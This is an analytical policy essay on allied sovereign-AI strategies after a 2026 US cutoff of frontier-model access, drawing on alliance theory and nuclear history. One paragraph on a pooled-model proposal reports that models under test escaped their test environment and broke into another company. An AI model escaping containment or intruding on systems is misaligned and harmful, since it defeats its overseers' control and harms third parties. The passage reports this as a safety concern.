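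Cosine calls Lumen Sovereign a frontier model, but the company's public support looks small for one. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* describes awards of up to 1 million hours of chip time for each start-up. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using almost 2.8 million chip hours to train V3, which it released in December 2024. Unless Cosine has a much larger award or a much more efficient method, its model will probably be specialised and lag well behind the leaders. It could still be valuable for reviewing secret documents on a network with no outside connection.

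ITPro's *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* reports that Cosine and other British firms have since asked the government for at least £20 billion over five years, 40 times the size of its Sovereign AI fund. The firms would receive some of the money. The government's latest awards point to a cheaper hedge. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* announced on 2 December 2026 that Arondite would help the armed forces run AI across their systems and that Doubleword would make computing more efficient. Neither contract is for a frontier model, but if Arondite's software makes models easier to swap, the Ministry of Defence would lose less when one became unavailable.

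Mistral supplies the French armed forces and plans to have 200 megawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2027 and 1 gigawatt by 2030, according to *Europe's AI champion Mistral defends military use of artificial intelligence* (Howcroft and Marchandon, 2026). The 2027 figure is less than a tenth of the 2.2 gigawatts planned for one Amazon campus that serves Anthropic. Mistral also has a narrow alliance with the German defence company Helsing, which described joint work on vision-language-action models (Helsing, 2025). These models take in images and instructions and produce actions, such as a drone's movements. They could make European weapons less dependent on American software, but they would not give a cyber agency anything like Mythos 5.

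Much of the European activity after June also concerns military software rather than frontier models. *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Macron and Chancellor Merz agreed in July to develop a shared digital defence system, starting from a French one called Arcadia. Arcadia's American rival is Palantir, whose software combines and analyses military data. In November Helsing launched another competitor to Palantir, called Clarity. An army could replace Palantir completely and still need an American model for the hardest analysis.

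The Asian and Canadian programmes grew out of similar concerns about dependence, combined with industrial policy. In August 2025 South Korea chose five teams to build national models, aiming for 95% of the performance of the world's best. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, one of the country's largest technology companies, partly for using a component from Qwen. The government evidently wanted a model free of foreign parts, even if that meant losing a strong team. Japan has paid for computing time for its developers since 2024, and Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that the government planned to spend about ¥1 trillion over five years on a large domestic model. Canada's strategy provides up to C$2 billion, mainly for computing power, and the government separately promised Cohere up to C$240 million.

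The June order may have sped some of this up, and politicians certainly cite the risk of being cut off. Reinier van Lanschot, one of Parliament's negotiators, warned that Europe's critical systems run on others' technology and "someone else can switch it off", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). But the order probably did not convince European leaders that they needed their own frontier model, because the Commission gave that goal less weight afterwards. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in September that Europe needed its own computing power, especially for national security, but did not have to develop frontier technology to gain the most value from it.

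### Three proposals for building a model together

The Oxford blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, published in November 2025, takes the opposite view. It is for "bridge powers", countries with researchers, data and computing power but too little of each to compete alone. Training costs the same however many countries later use the model, so sharing the cost makes sense. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive rights to the model in proportion, as countries do at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Governments would oversee the project, and its managers would run it day to day.

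The blueprint does not settle who would hold the weights. The founders could license the model to members, run it centrally for all of them, publish it, or combine these methods. The blueprint also gives no voting rule. A short memo can understandably omit these terms, but they are the ones a government would most want to see before paying.

The memo's evidence on resources is mixed. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as having ties to countries other than the United States and China. Some of those 87 were born outside the two countries but now work for American companies, and persuading them to move would be expensive. The memo also relied on Europe having five gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. The European Commission opened its formal call for the gigafactories only on 30 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological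 Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026), and they are unlikely to operate before 2028.

In August 2026, two contributors to the blueprint, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, returned to the idea in *Access is Not Safety*. They suggest starting with a small group of countries that share costs, access and key decisions. Sweden could bring low-carbon electricity, researchers and investors, and other members could bring more chips. Distributed training, in which data centres in different countries work on the same model, would let members pool their computing power without building one enormous site. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey accept that nobody has demonstrated the newest methods at the scale of the largest models, and that Europe has only about a tenth of America's working AI computing power. Pooling makes better use of Europe's existing chips without increasing their number.

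Their main addition is about safety. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environment and broken into another company, and Anthropic found three similar intrusions by its own models. Unlike a customer with guaranteed access, an owner has a say in how a developer trains or tests such models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey admit that a multinational partnership would not automatically be more careful. Members anxious to catch up with America might well cut corners, though they would not also face pressure from shareholders.

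Belfield proposed a different arrangement in 2024, led by the United States. Allied governments, technology companies and large investors would pay for a shared computing cluster, much as allies paid towards the F-35, and train frontier models on it. Dutch, Korean, Japanese and Taiwanese firms would supply equipment and chips, and Britain and Canada would supply researchers. The US government would make the decisions after notifying or consulting the others. Belfield also considers consensus and majority voting but expects neither, because the United States would not risk deadlock or being outvoted.

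The cluster would be in the United States, under American security. Members could use the model over a network, or the project could send the weights to licensed organisations in each country, which would be monitored to prevent copying and dangerous changes. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations. He thinks such a project would be more legitimate and safer than one run by a company or by the US government alone, but the least feasible of the three.

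### Whether owning a share solves the commitment problem

In Belfield's version, allies would still face most of the commitment problem after joining the project, because Washington would make the decisions, the machines would be on American soil, and allies would pay before they knew how Washington would treat them in a crisis. He points out that dissatisfied members could leave, but a member that had already handed over its money and its best researchers would have little left to withdraw, as Britain discovered after pooling its atomic research. Sending weights to each country would improve the allies' position considerably, so they have good reason to insist on it before joining.

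In a partnership without the United States, the members' governments would own the model, so no private company would have to choose between its contract with Sweden and an order from the US government. That would remove a serious weakness, but members could still fail one another. If a French data centre served the model to every member and a large cyberattack hit Europe, France might put its own agencies first, and Sweden would then depend on France much as it now depends on the United States.

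Abecassis and colleagues argue that members' differing interests would make it harder to cut everyone off. That is probably right if service continues by default and a large majority must vote to end it. It would be wrong if any member could veto continued service, or if the host could shut the service down on its own. A copy of the weights in each country would protect members' use of the current model. As with copies of an American model, though, thieves would have more targets, and a member that quarrelled with the rest could lose access to the next version.

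All members would remain dependent on American chips, as the blueprint acknowledges in its notes. Joint ownership would still improve on hosted access, because chips already installed in Sweden would keep working for years. Members would have to rely on a promise, but they would have time to respond if it were broken.

### The case for access over ownership

Ren Ito, a former Japanese diplomat who co-founded the Tokyo company Sakana AI, thinks allies should focus on access to leading models rather than ownership. In *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US* (Ito, 2026), written two weeks after the June order, he argues that leading models lose their advantage within months, so even a country that spent tens of billions might own something outdated. A government that can switch quickly between models has less to fear from losing any one of them, which weakens a supplier's threat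 to cut it off. He also wants governments to be able to test models themselves, so that a foreign company does not decide for them which ones are good enough.

Ito has a commercial interest, since Sakana AI works on combining models from different developers. But his argument from speed is strong and fits how governments behave. Participants in a British parliamentary discussion in February 2026 broadly agreed that sovereignty meant control and resilience more than self-sufficiency, according to City AM's *UK AI plans fall short without backing home firms, warns UKAI*. The weakness in his argument is the phrase "reliable access to frontier intelligence wherever it emerges", because frontier intelligence currently emerges mainly in one country. After an American order, switching would help only if one of the alternatives were an open or non-American model good enough for the job.

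Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, suggests that allies make their access more reliable by attracting American developers' data centres. If a company broke its contract with the host country, the host could shut down the company's machines there. Leicht notes that all of Europe's public supercomputers have about 57,000 AI chips, while Anthropic alone was due to use around a million of Amazon's. Letting American companies build is therefore much faster than catching up with them. The threat of a shutdown would deter a developer tempted to sell its capacity to a higher bidder. It would be a weaker deterrent in a repeat of June, when disobeying Washington would have exposed Anthropic to criminal penalties at home.

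Allied states can combine owning AI systems with access to American ones, because each suits different work. The German Marshall Fund expects Europe to move national security data gradually onto its own systems while businesses stay with American ones. A government may be content to use a model a year behind the best on a secret archive. But a year's lag is too long when it needs to find flaws in a power grid before an attacker does, and no European programme yet offers an alternative to American access.

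### Whether Washington would try to stop an allied project

Some allies under American nuclear protection have wanted nuclear weapons of their own. In *Atomic Assurance* (2018), the political scientist Alexander Lanoszka examined allies' nuclear ambitions, mainly in West Germany, Japan and South Korea. He found that American troops stationed nearby did much to make the nuclear guarantee believable, and that allies became more interested in the bomb when those troops seemed likely to leave. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, around the time that President Nixon withdrew an American division. It tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium but cancelled the purchase in 1976, after the United States cast doubt on financing for South Korea's reactors and on its wider support for the country.

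In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), Gene Gerzhoy found that West Germany's leaders persistently doubted American protection and wanted nuclear weapons of their own, until Washington threatened to abandon them if they went ahead. Many scholars had assumed that the country went without nuclear weapons because it felt protected. Gerzhoy argues that threats of abandonment work when the ally depends heavily on the guarantor and believes that giving way will keep the protection in place. Without that assurance, a threat would only confirm the ally's reason for wanting the bomb.

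Lanoszka thinks threats of abandonment mattered less. He concludes that stopping a programme is harder than preventing one from starting, and that an ally's economic and technological dependence on the United States does most to reverse a programme that has begun. The two scholars disagree about which kind of pressure mattered, but an allied frontier project would be exposed to both, because it would need American chips and many of its members would need American troops. Japan and South Korea would find pressure especially hard to resist, and Belfield doubts that they could join a project against Washington's wishes. France would be in a better position because it has its own nuclear weapons.

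Washington has less reason to stop allies from building their own AI than it had with nuclear weapons. A German bomb might have provoked a Soviet attack and drawn the United States into a nuclear war, whereas an allied AI model would mainly take customers from American companies and give thieves another model to steal. So far, Washington has let Mistral and Cohere buy American chips, and its export programme offers to connect allied AI companies with American technology. The friction over Europe's plans is mostly commercial. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that critics, most of them from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory and worry about losing access to the European market.

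That tolerance may partly reflect how far behind allied developers are. If a partnership trained a model as good as Mythos 5 at breaking into networks and proposed to publish the weights, American officials would fear uncontrolled spread, as they did in June. They could delay chip shipments or attach security conditions to them. Leicht expects them to restrict chips and remote computing if an American developer tried to move to Europe, though losing Anthropic would provoke them far more than a new European model would.

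Their place in the chip supply chain gives allies some protection against such pressure. Belfield thinks the possibility of a rival project could even persuade Washington to offer them a proper share in an American one. Their own disagreements may be the greater obstacle. In 1957 and 1958 West Germany, France and Italy secretly planned to develop nuclear weapons together, but de Gaulle ended the arrangement because he wanted a French bomb. If Lanoszka is right that prevention is easier than reversal, Washington's best opportunity to discourage an allied AI project is before the members have bought the chips. Offering reliable access to American models would have fewer drawbacks than threats.

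## Whether reassuring other partners explains the commitments

The reassurance claim holds that a state makes or keeps an AI commitment to one ally partly because other partners are watching. For example, Washington might offer Japan reliable access to frontier AI both to keep Japan from building a rival model and to convince South Korea and Australia that the United States keeps its promises. The claim does not cover commitments meant to reassure only the ally that receives them, which is a simpler and more common motive.

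### The four premises

The claim is true only if the onlookers affect what the guarantor does. It usually rests on four premises:

- Other partners observe the act.
- They draw conclusions from it about how the guarantor would treat them.
- The guarantor expects them to do so.
- That expectation changes the guarantor's decision.

Partners almost certainly noticed the shutdown of June 2026, but the request to keep models from Britain's AISI was secret until Politico reported it in September. If Washington quietly gives a ministry early use of a model, other partners can't be reassured by it because they don't know about it.

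The old dispute about reputation is over whether a state's partners draw conclusions from how it treats its other allies, and the events of 2026 do little to settle it. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Japan, Australia, South Korea and other Pacific allies were growing nervous in the months when the United States cut its forces in Poland and Lithuania. The cuts may have contributed to their nervousness, but these allies also had worries closer to home.

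The guarantor may keep a promise because it expects other allies to react, even if that expectation is wrong. In the earlier example, Washington would lose 2 units a year by breaking a promise to one ally, and it had to value each year at 83% or more of the year before to keep its word. Suppose two similar allies are watching and would do nothing, but American officials see a 50% chance that both would end their arrangements. The officials then expect to lose 4 units a year by breaking the promise, and the threshold falls to 71%. A government that valued next year at 75% of this year would keep its promise only because of this mistaken expectation. Henry showed that American officials made a similar mistake in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55.

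The expectation of reassuring other partners also has to affect the decision. Suppose Washington weighs the drawbacks of restoring an ally's access at 3 and the direct benefits at 5. Officials may sincerely hope that other partners notice, but they would restore access anyway. If the direct benefits were only 2.5 and officials valued the effect on other partners at 1, they would restore access only because of that effect. Public statements rarely show which situation applies, because officials can truthfully mention the confidence of allies in both.

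### Why guarantors reassure anyone

Reassuring an ally weakens the guarantor's bargaining position, because allies that fear abandonment are easier to press for money or troops. Blankenship (2018), in *Promises under Pressure*, argues that guarantors reassure an ally anyway if it could credibly go its own way, by developing nuclear weapons, strengthening its army or finding other partners. On this argument, the more an ally's departure would harm the guarantor, the more reassurance the ally should receive.

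American nuclear policy offers some support for this explanation. In *Toward a New Strategic Approach to U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, Gasser (2025) gives two main reasons for protecting allies with nuclear weapons: deterring attacks on them and keeping them from building their own. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, warned President Kennedy that the number of nuclear-armed states could triple within a decade.

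Blankenship tested his theory on American allies between 1950 and 2010. For each ally and year, he counted the times a president publicly reaffirmed the commitment to protect it, and added visits by presidents and secretaries of state. The public statements averaged only eight a year for all allies together, he wrote in an article for Good Authority, a political science site.

His main model uses 1,345 yearly observations of individual allies. Its coefficients imply that doubling the size of an ally's economy was associated with about 28% more reassurance, and that an ally with at least a small working nuclear reactor received about 57% more than one without. Allies that also had alliances without the United States seemed to receive more reassurance, though that result was significant only at the 10% level. Being beside an important sea passage made no measurable difference, and neither did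 most measures of the threat from a shared enemy, although allies with more hostile disputes with that enemy did receive more reassurance.

Presidential visits are the weakest part of the measure, because presidents travel to large economies such as Britain and Japan for trade and other reasons as well as defence. Blankenship's case studies of West Germany, Japan, South Korea and Britain in the 1960s and 1970s partly address this objection by showing that American officials used reassurance to discourage allies from seeking nuclear weapons or closer relations with Moscow.

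If Washington restored Britain's access because it feared that Britain would otherwise work around it, that would fit Blankenship's theory whether or not Washington also wanted to reassure other partners. One of his findings is relevant to those other partners. Presidents who oversaw the end of long wars, such as Korea and Vietnam, gave allies about 25% more reassurance. They may have expected allies to treat a withdrawal from one country as a warning about their own. But Congress was also more likely to call for troops to leave allied territory after such wars, so allies had direct reasons to worry. The result is also only marginally significant once Blankenship controls for the behaviour of adversaries.

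Lin (2025), in *Reassurance after Abandonment*, comes closer to testing the claim. Using data on American material support from 1950 to 1989, Lin found that after abandoning a state, the United States increased military aid to others in the same region, though not necessarily to its formal allies. Archival studies of the Taiwan Strait crisis and the Iranian Revolution trace officials' concern about being seen to keep promises. Lin concludes that this concern leads guarantors to reassure states that are near the abandoned one or strategically important, not partners worldwide.

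The United States may have given part of the extra aid to strengthen its partners, because losing Iran as an ally in 1979 had made the region more dangerous for it. It would have wanted this even if none of them doubted its word. Lin's finding also concerns how a guarantor helps other partners after it has failed one. If the United States can repair its reputation by helping the neighbours, it has less reason to keep the original promise. The proposed Multilateral Force was similar in that it offered West Germany something new after Britain had received Polaris.

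### Which measures allies find convincing

Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg studied which military measures reassure allies, relying largely on surveys of defence experts in the Baltic states and Central Europe. Mastro, in *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, summarises their work. They compared four measures, which differ in how much resolve and how much military capability they show:

- tripwires, which are small forces whose loss would draw the guarantor into a war
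- fighting forces, such as a large ground deployment or a permanent base
- temporary demonstrations, such as exercises
- forces stationed offshore

Fighting forces made the experts feel safest, presumably because they show resolve and can also fight.

Mastro doubts that the findings apply to Asia. She argues that a force acts as a tripwire because of the danger it faces, not because it is small, and that judging its capability requires considering the enemy's. She also thinks temporary operations near China are risky enough to show resolve.

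Ordinary citizens seem to value words more than the experts did. In *Credibility in crises*, Sukin and Lanoszka (2024) ran a survey experiment in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania in March 2022, just after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Respondents evaluated military deployments, summits, economic sanctions and public reaffirmations of security guarantees. They favoured sanctions and public statements, partly because these carry less risk of escalation. *Reassuring allies in times of crisis* (2025), an experiment with South Korean citizens, also found significant effects for diplomatic statements and for conventional and nuclear signals.

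The timing may explain some of the difference, since sending more troops in March 2022 could have looked like a step towards war. For AI, the experts' view is the better guide, because officials decide whether an agency should rely on a foreign model. A model running on servers in an allied country is the closest equivalent to a permanent base, because it is useful every day and hard to remove quickly. Hosted access is more like a fleet offshore, and a single joint test is like an exercise. Mastro's point about capability also applies, since a model a year behind the attackers' tools would not reassure a competent defender, however securely the ally held it.

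All three studies examine how an ally reacts to measures taken on its own behalf. None tests the claim about onlookers, which would require finding out whether, for example, an American base in Poland makes Japan feel safer.

### What each explanation would leave behind

The United States could give an ally access or sign an agreement with it for four other reasons. It may have a direct interest in the ally's security, want something in return, be responding to lobbying by companies, or have finished checking that a model is safe. Several of these can be true at once, but each should leave different evidence.

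| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring other partners | Officials discuss how other allies will react, and brief those allies or announce the decision prominently | Officials act quietly and do nothing to inform the onlookers |
| Direct interest | Access goes to systems that American forces or companies depend on, whether or not anyone hears of it | The ally's security has little effect on the United States |
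| Bargaining leverage | The ally makes a concession at about the same time, and Washington keeps the power to withdraw access | Washington grants firm access while the ally refuses to give way |
| Company lobbying | Company executives meet officials, and the terms suit the company's products and customers | The companies accepted the restriction without objecting |
| Finished security review | Officials have test results or a repaired flaw, and release that particular model to allies and others alike | Officials change the rule for models that nobody has tested yet |

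It is useful to compare what officials say with what they give up to support it. In May 2026 the Trump administration was assuring allies that its commitment to Europe's defence remained undiminished, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. In the same week, European allies told reporters that the Pentagon would shrink the forces it planned to send quickly in a crisis. Reassurances are therefore weak evidence of what this administration will give up to keep allies' confidence.

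### The lifting of controls on 30 June

The claim about onlookers fits the June restrictions poorly, because Commerce cut off every foreign user at once, leaving hardly any onlookers. Allies were thinking about their own losses. Lifting the controls could reassure them, but only as parties directly affected by the decision.

The clearest statement about reassurance came from Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. She said she would attend NATO's summit in Ankara partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access to AI models, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*. The Commerce Department had lifted the controls a week before the summit, which is consistent with wanting to avoid a quarrel there. But Shaheen belongs to the opposition and had no known part in the decision.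 Her remark shows that one American politician expected allies to lose confidence, but not that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, lifted the controls to reassure them.

The administration did not appear eager to use the summit to reassure anyone about AI. The State Department's cyber bureau planned to send nobody because of an internal reorganisation, and an official expected the closing statement to mention AI and cybersecurity only briefly. This evidence is not conclusive, since a former NATO official told Politico that allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they lack consensus and would probably talk privately instead.

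The order in which Washington restored access is better evidence of its motives. Commerce let American institutions use Claude Mythos 5 again before allied defenders, although including a small group of vetted allies would have been an easy way to reassure the rest. Officials who mainly wanted to calm allies would probably also have offered them some protection against another cutoff, such as notice or consultation.

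The record fits a security review combined with a negotiation with Anthropic better than it fits an effort to reassure other partners. The company's concessions concerned safeguards and cooperation with the government, and Claude Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, whether or not their countries were allies. Lutnick's announcement emphasised American leadership rather than allies, but he had also left the original restriction unexplained, so this emphasis is weak evidence.

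The controls may also have served as leverage. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration five days before the United States lifted them, and Axios described the administration as expecting partners to help the United States win the AI race. But no public document connects the signature to the models, and the Commission's spokesperson refused to bargain over EU law the day after the controls ended. The public record does not show whether officials had Ankara or Brussels in mind when they chose the date, though Commerce's internal messages from the last week of June might.

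### The October reversal on AISI

The dispute over AISI is a better test, because Washington had singled out one ally's testers and other allies could see it. Canada and Japan also have AI safety institutes and might reasonably have wondered whether theirs would be next.

The US government did nothing visible to reassure its other partners. It left the Telegraph and Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, to make the news public, and it is not known to have offered the Canadian or Japanese institutes anything similar. US officials could have spoken to those governments privately, but they would normally announce a decision meant as a signal to several allies.

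British accounts attribute the commitments to Britain's own diplomacy, including Narayan's lobbying and a summit with the king. Blankenship's theory suggests this might have worked because Britain could take its diplomacy elsewhere, even though it could not switch to another supplier. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had told the UN General Assembly in September that Britain wanted to act as an "honest broker" on global standards for frontier AI. LBC reported that he would make this the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency, although Trump had said he would resist attempts to rein in the technology. Washington may have preferred a British institute that worked closely with American developers to one with a public grievance against them. This is a guess about motive, but it does not depend on how other partners would react.

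If Washington wanted Britain to soften its position in return, it seems to have obtained little. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) reported that Narayan was about to argue that developers could not be left to regulate themselves, and expected the two governments to clash over regulation. A private concession might still emerge, for example in what Britain proposes to the G20.

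Company lobbying is a less well-supported explanation here than in June. Politico reported, and Kommersant repeated, that the developers did not object to the September request. Executives did take part in the conversations that Narayan credited, so they may have helped the effort without starting it.

American agencies could have finished their review by the time the Telegraph reported the change, 17 days after Politico revealed the request. The June executive order allows 30 days for American testing. But if they had only finished examining certain models, Washington could have released those to AISI and kept the request in place for later ones. The Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request altogether. Whether AISI receives the next model while American agencies are still testing it will show which account is right.

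Britain may also have benefited from a wider change in policy. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, an unusual step for an administration that had resisted binding safety rules. No American official appears to have explained the reversal publicly. The claim that British diplomacy brought it about therefore depends mainly on British sources, and ministers had an interest in taking the credit.

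### The San Francisco Declaration

The US government did state a reason for the Declaration of November 2026, and it was a direct interest. In a release reproduced by Tulsa Today, the State Department argued that no nation could secure the foundations of AI alone. Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, reports that on the same day the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop companies headquartered in China from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. This supports the stated reason, because Washington would find the rule easier to enforce with help from signatories such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

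The timing is also consistent with reassurance. The governments signed days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where the two sides expected to discuss AI safety, according to VOA. An ally might have feared that Trump would trade technology controls for something else he wanted from China, and a joint text just before the meeting could have eased that fear. But the timing is equally consistent with a warning to Beijing or an attempt to improve Trump's bargaining position.

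The Declaration's contents make it unlikely that the commitments were meant to reassure other partners about access. Washington would have given up almost nothing by repeating Pax Silica's weak access clause, but the Declaration left it out. The commitments may still have been meant to reassure partners that American policy towards China would hold steady, but establishing this would require the State Department's planning papers, including those on how officials chose the date of the retreat where the governments signed. Company lobbying could also have shaped the text, though no public evidence of it has emerged. Whether a security review had finished is irrelevant, because the Declaration released no model.

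### The renewal between Britain and Canada

Neither Britain nor Canada controls a leading frontier model, so neither was guaranteeing others access to one. Their October partnership renewed an agreement from May 2024, long before Washington withheld any model from allies. They might well have renewed it even if nothing had gone wrong in 2026. Each gets warnings and test methods from the other, which are useful whether or not the partnership reassures anyone else.

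Both governments could also have meant the renewal to reassure other states. It might have signalled to other middle-sized powers that cooperation would continue without the United States, or to the United States that its intelligence partners were improving their security. The published text gives no reason to prefer either interpretation, and its commitments are so limited that a direct interest in sharing information is enough to explain them. Cabinet papers or diplomatic messages could show whether either audience influenced the timing or wording.

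### When allies reassure the guarantor

Smaller allies may also make commitments to reassure Washington. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the Baltic states' caution towards Trump partly to their need to keep American troops. Estonia has said it hosts only about 600 US troops, but a Russian attack could kill some of them in its first days, which would make the war a direct challenge to the United States. The Atlantic Council's *European allies can boost NATO unity at the Ankara summit* recommended that Europeans promise more ground forces for the Baltic states, in part to show a sceptical American administration that they are committed.

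Allies had this worry long before Trump. Schuessler and Shifrinson (2019), in *The Shadow of Exit from NATO*, show that allies already faced the possibility of an American departure in the alliance's early years. Blankenship found that doubts about American reliability after Vietnam helped Washington obtain large contributions from West Germany and South Korea, which were especially exposed to attack. Because such doubts can help a guarantor obtain contributions, it has a reason to leave some of those doubts in place.

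This could help explain why European governments signed the Pax Silica Declaration while Washington was withholding models from them. A government that fears losing access can sign to show that it would protect American technology and cooperate on export controls. But because signing is easy, it should do little to persuade American officials who worry about leaks. Paying for secure data centres or prosecuting chip smugglers would be more convincing.

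The Dutch government and the European Commission gave economic reasons for signing. Those reasons are plausible, but governments seldom admit that they want to please a stronger ally, so how they enforce their controls will be better evidence of their motives. A government that signed to please Washington will probably concentrate on the cases American officials notice, while one that wanted the controls has reason to enforce them in other cases too.
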